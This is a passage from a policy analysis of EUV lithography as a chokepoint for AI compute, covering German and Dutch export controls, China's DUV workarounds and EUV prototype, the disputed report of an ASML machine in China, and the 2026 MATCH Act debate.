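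Germany's veto is weaker than its place in the supply chain suggests. Mirrors shipped from Oberkochen to ASML's factory in the Netherlands stay inside the EU, so the ordinary export rule doesn't let the German government block them. The rule applies when Zeiss or Trumpf sells a listed part directly to a customer in China. Such sales matter because a country that can't buy an EUV machine may try to collect the parts for one.

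McGuire sees a gap in allied controls on components. The United States has put most Chinese toolmakers on its Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods, and so blocks parts as well as finished machines. Its allies have no equivalent. By his account, they control a component only if its maker designed it specially for a tool they already ban throughout China. A Zeiss mirror for an EUV machine and Trumpf's drive laser should meet that description. A good vacuum pump, sensor or general-purpose laser probably doesn't, and a Chinese toolmaker can buy it from a European or Japanese firm after an American one has refused. McGuire would close the gap by applying the Foreign Direct Product Rule to every Chinese toolmaker.

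That would force Germany to decide, and it has been less willing to cooperate than the fourth premise assumes. *A Chip War Made in Germany?* (Germann, Rolf and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways for Washington to reach German firms: it can ask Berlin to copy American controls, or apply its own law abroad. American officials tried the first. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported in April that they had gone to Berlin wanting Zeiss to hold back key parts, but the two governments had no formal deal when the paper was published in July. The Centre for European Reform (2024) attributed Germany's reluctance to its firms' sales in China and fear of retaliation, and noted that China was an important market and production base for both Zeiss and Trumpf.

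Germann and colleagues studied three other German suppliers to the chip industry, Siemens, Merck and SÜSS MicroTec. All three relied heavily on American technology but still delayed compliance or reorganised to limit their legal exposure. The researchers attribute this to the German car industry, which has close ties to the country's chip suppliers and a lot to lose in China. They didn't study Zeiss or Trumpf, so the explanation may not apply to those firms. But the cases show that a firm in an allied country can depend on the United States and still be slow to comply.

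The legal picture also undercuts many Europeans' hope that ASML gives Europe power of its own. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, argues that it mostly doesn't. Less than 1% of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe, the light source is American, and individual member states control export licensing, so Washington can deal with The Hague alone. Researchers at the Brussels think tank Bruegel reply that the United States needs Dutch cooperation, and that this need is a form of leverage. Casteels accepts the reasoning but thinks the dependence is lopsided, because it would be far harder for the Dutch to replace American markets and components than for Washington to do without Dutch consent.

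Dylan's interviews with former American officials support his argument. The officials gave several reasons for not using the Foreign Direct Product Rule against the Netherlands sooner, chiefly that they valued the alliance. None mentioned fearing that the Dutch would retaliate by withholding ASML's machines.

The United States can do a great deal to restrict advanced compute, more easily with Dutch and German help, but the Netherlands and Germany would struggle to use the same chokepoint against American wishes. The conclusion that "those countries can restrict" it therefore needs rewording. This imbalance makes it easier to deny machines to China, since there are fewer governments to persuade. But an international monitoring system based on the EUV supply chain would be harder to build, because other countries would have to trust the United States not to use it for its own ends.

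## What has the record of export controls shown about this chokepoint?

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and the Dutch government has blocked their export since 2019. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), ASML has never sold one to a Chinese customer. So far, a few governments have been able to stop a country from buying the machine, but it is harder to say how much this limits China's compute.

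### What the denial achieved

In October 2022 the United States extended its export controls to advanced chips and many of the tools for making them. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026) that China has only 1–2% of the production capacity of the American-led chip industry. They are writing about AI chips, so the comparison is mainly with Nvidia and the other companies whose chips TSMC makes.

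The Chinese electronics company Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025. Most of them contained TSMC silicon that Huawei had stockpiled before American rules cut off the supply, so China's own factories made far fewer than the total suggests. Huawei is aiming for 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, in 2026, and Chinese factories will have to make more of them as the stockpile runs out. One accelerator can contain more than one die, so this target isn't necessarily twice the 2025 output.

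These figures fit the claim that the chokepoint works, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from EUV rather than the other controls. Fedasiuk and Torres name memory and packaging as bottlenecks for China, alongside processors. Reuters has more direct evidence from three people, who said that export restrictions had for years slowed China's progress towards making its own chips, and had held back Huawei's production of advanced ones. At least two of them were familiar with China's own EUV project, and they had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

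### Advanced chips without EUV

SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker whose main customer is Huawei, had no EUV machine, but in 2022 it sold 7-nanometre chips made with repeated DUV exposures. The American Enterprise Institute paper estimates that Chinese factories need 1.5 to 2 times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

The paper puts the cost of SMIC's next smaller process, 5-nanometre, at 40–50% above TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%, so up to four chips in five don't work. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 60% (an assumed figure), each working SMIC chip would cost more than four times as much at the 20% yield. A company competing on price couldn't sustain that for long, but a buyer with no legal access to TSMC might pay it.

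Governments were slow to restrict the older machines. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States reportedly reached an informal agreement in January 2023. The Dutch government tightened its rules on the more advanced DUV machines that September, partly revoked a licence for two models late in the year, and widened its controls again in September 2024. Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stock up. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese chipmakers bought about 90 of the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2024.

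By their calculation, each of those machines could expose up to 2.4 million wafers a year if it never stopped. Even though each wafer goes through the machines many times, they conclude that the 90 machines could support several million 7-nanometre wafers a year, far more than Huawei needed for its 2025 shipments.

The supply of immersion machines doesn't seem to be what limits Huawei at present. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and only 20% of them work, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers to reach its target of 1.6 million dies. According to the paper, a 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and a dozen or so of those need two to four exposures each, so 120 exposures per wafer is a cautious estimate. That comes to 16 million exposures, or the work of seven machines running without a break. At half that speed, 14 would be enough, and China has several hundred.

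If this is roughly right, a ban on new machines would have little effect on Huawei's output in the next year or two, because low yields, other equipment, memory and packaging would matter more. The number of machines would become important if China wanted to catch up with TSMC's customers. By the same calculation, making 50 times Huawei's target would take more than 300 machines running at full speed on AI chips alone, and China needs many of its machines for other products. So DUV weakens the claim that China can't make advanced AI chips without EUV, but not the claim that it would struggle to make as many as its rivals.

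### The Chinese EUV machine

China is also trying to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year, using some second-hand parts from older ASML machines. The prototype generated EUV light but hadn't produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

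The report relies largely on two anonymous people and gives no figure for the power of the light source. But it describes an effort much larger than a laboratory experiment, in which Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes, and people recruited from ASML worked under false names.

The target dates refer to the first working chips, which come well before mass production. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and did not get to commercial chips until 2019. It took eight years to get from its 2010 machine, with the one-watt source, to a source strong enough for volume production. If the Shenzhen machine was at a similar stage in early 2025, the same pace would put volume production in about 2033. China could be faster because it knows that the method works and has hired people who helped develop it, or slower because it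 doesn't have Zeiss, which supplied ASML's optics.

This also makes the forecasts less contradictory than they seem. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, and McGuire quoted an estimate of 10 to 15 years for matching ASML's best machines. Both could be right even if the prototype makes a chip in 2030.

According to Reuters' sources, the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers have struggled to get optics like those from Zeiss. The Changchun Institute of Optics, a state laboratory, got the machine running by finding a way to feed EUV light into its optical system. The optics still need a lot of refinement.

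The three suppliers therefore look unequal as chokepoints. The prototype already generates EUV light, as Cymer's source does, but Jeff Koch of the research firm SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, said the progress would be meaningful only if the source was powerful, reliable and clean enough. He had no doubt that this was technically feasible and saw it as a question of time. China's recruits include Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Reuters names no comparable recruit from Zeiss.

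There are also several ways to make EUV light, as the start-ups competing with ASML's source show. A particle accelerator, for example, can produce it without tin droplets. A machine with such a source would not need Cymer's apparatus or Trumpf's drive laser, but it would still need mirrors.

A builder can make up for a weak component in the light source more easily than for a bad mirror. The Shenzhen team made its machine many times larger than ASML's to get more power, which is awkward but possible in a state laboratory. More power can compensate for mirrors that absorb too much light, but not for misshapen mirrors that blur the image. If only one of the three firms can hold China back for another decade, it is probably Zeiss.

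### Did an EUV machine reach China?

In June 2026 the dispute turned to whether China already had an ASML EUV machine. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that the government believed one could be operating there (Gore-Langton, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any part specially designed for one, and that it would be nearly impossible for anyone to move or run one without its knowledge.

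The American government published no evidence. Unnamed senior officials said they had signs that ASML was not acting in good faith, including exports of EUV-related equipment, but declined to give details because the information was sensitive. ASML denied those exports too.

ASML has the better case on the public evidence, because its accusers offered nothing that anyone could check. But the count of 340 machines, including decommissioned ones, comes from ASML itself. A cabinet member raised the allegation in several meetings, yet neither side pointed to an independent register that could settle it. The small number of machines makes checking practical, but it would still require inspectors to visit every factory that has one and compare serial numbers.

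The Shenzhen prototype also makes claims of diversion harder to judge. Signs of a working EUV light source in China would once have pointed to a diverted ASML machine, but now they could come from the prototype. And parts are much harder to track than a whole machine.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026, mainly to close the gap that DUV machines leave. The bill would write existing American restrictions on chipmaking tools into law and extend them to more immersion machines. It would also give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules, including limits on servicing machines that are already in China. If they refused, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies through the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

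*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, sets out the case for the bill. The executive branch has not substantively updated its chip controls since December 2024 and has considered loosening them. A law would stop a president from trading the controls away in negotiations with Beijing. Supporters also think the current rules are unfair because they bar American toolmakers from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can still do so.

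Servicing is probably the most important part, because China already has so many machines. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in the factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines could be useless within a year without that staff.

ChinaTalk doubts that the effect would be so dramatic. ASML hires many of its service engineers in China, and if the company left, Chinese chipmakers could hire the same people. Parts would be harder to replace, though how hard depends on the supplier. An immersion machine gets its light from an excimer laser, a gas laser that needs regular replacement. Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton both make these lasers, and the Beijing firm RSLaser might be able to supply replacements. Cymer is therefore a weaker chokepoint for DUV than for EUV. DUV machines don't use Trumpf's drive laser, but Zeiss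 still makes their lenses.

China has no good substitute yet for a complete lithography machine, though ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools, which cut patterns and lay down thin films, are already at or near the level that advanced chips require. If ASML's machines in China stopped working, advanced chipmaking there might not recover for some years.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which cites Reuters. ASML has an interest in making this argument because it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

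The record partly supports Dassen. In 2019, the Dutch government blocked exports and China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts from abroad. China's EUV project dates from about the same time. But the timing alone doesn't show that the export ban caused the project. One of Reuters' sources said that China wanted the United States "100% kicked out" of its supply chains, and a government with that aim would probably want its own machines even if it could buy ASML's. The people who described the project also said that the restrictions had slowed China down, so controls can delay a country's success even if they make it try harder.

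Dassen's argument is more convincing for DUV than for EUV. No Chinese chipmaker can buy an EUV machine now, so a stricter ban would hardly change its incentives. But Chinese factories still buy ASML's immersion DUV machines, which leaves Chinese toolmakers with fewer customers and less chance to learn from failures in daily production. That kind of learning was essential to ASML's own progress. A ban would give Chinese toolmakers both the customers and the experience. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a report that SMIC is already testing the first Chinese-built immersion machine. Someone who thinks the next few years will decide the competition in AI could accept Dassen's prediction and still support the bill.

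The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. In November its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" and said each country should set its own export rules, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Allies have resisted this kind of pressure before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington gave in within months. ChinaTalk thinks the comparison is weak, since the United States has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years and the bill threatens some companies' sales more than any ally's security.

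Dutch opposition to the bill grew in early December. Parliament sent Congress a letter arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On 4 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said his cabinet would write too. He called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). He added that several European countries wanted to act together. The Dutch government has blocked EUV exports for seven years, so it disagrees with the bill's supporters about how far the controls should go and who decides.

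The bill nevertheless gained support in Washington that week. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) lists the MATCH Act among them and says that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress had not passed the package as of 4 December.

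Negotiators had also softened the bill's rules on servicing, according to Faisal. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the revised version would require American permission. The law's effect on China's existing machines would depend on how often the administration granted permission, although the bill's supporters wanted a law partly because they didn't trust the administration to keep the controls in place.
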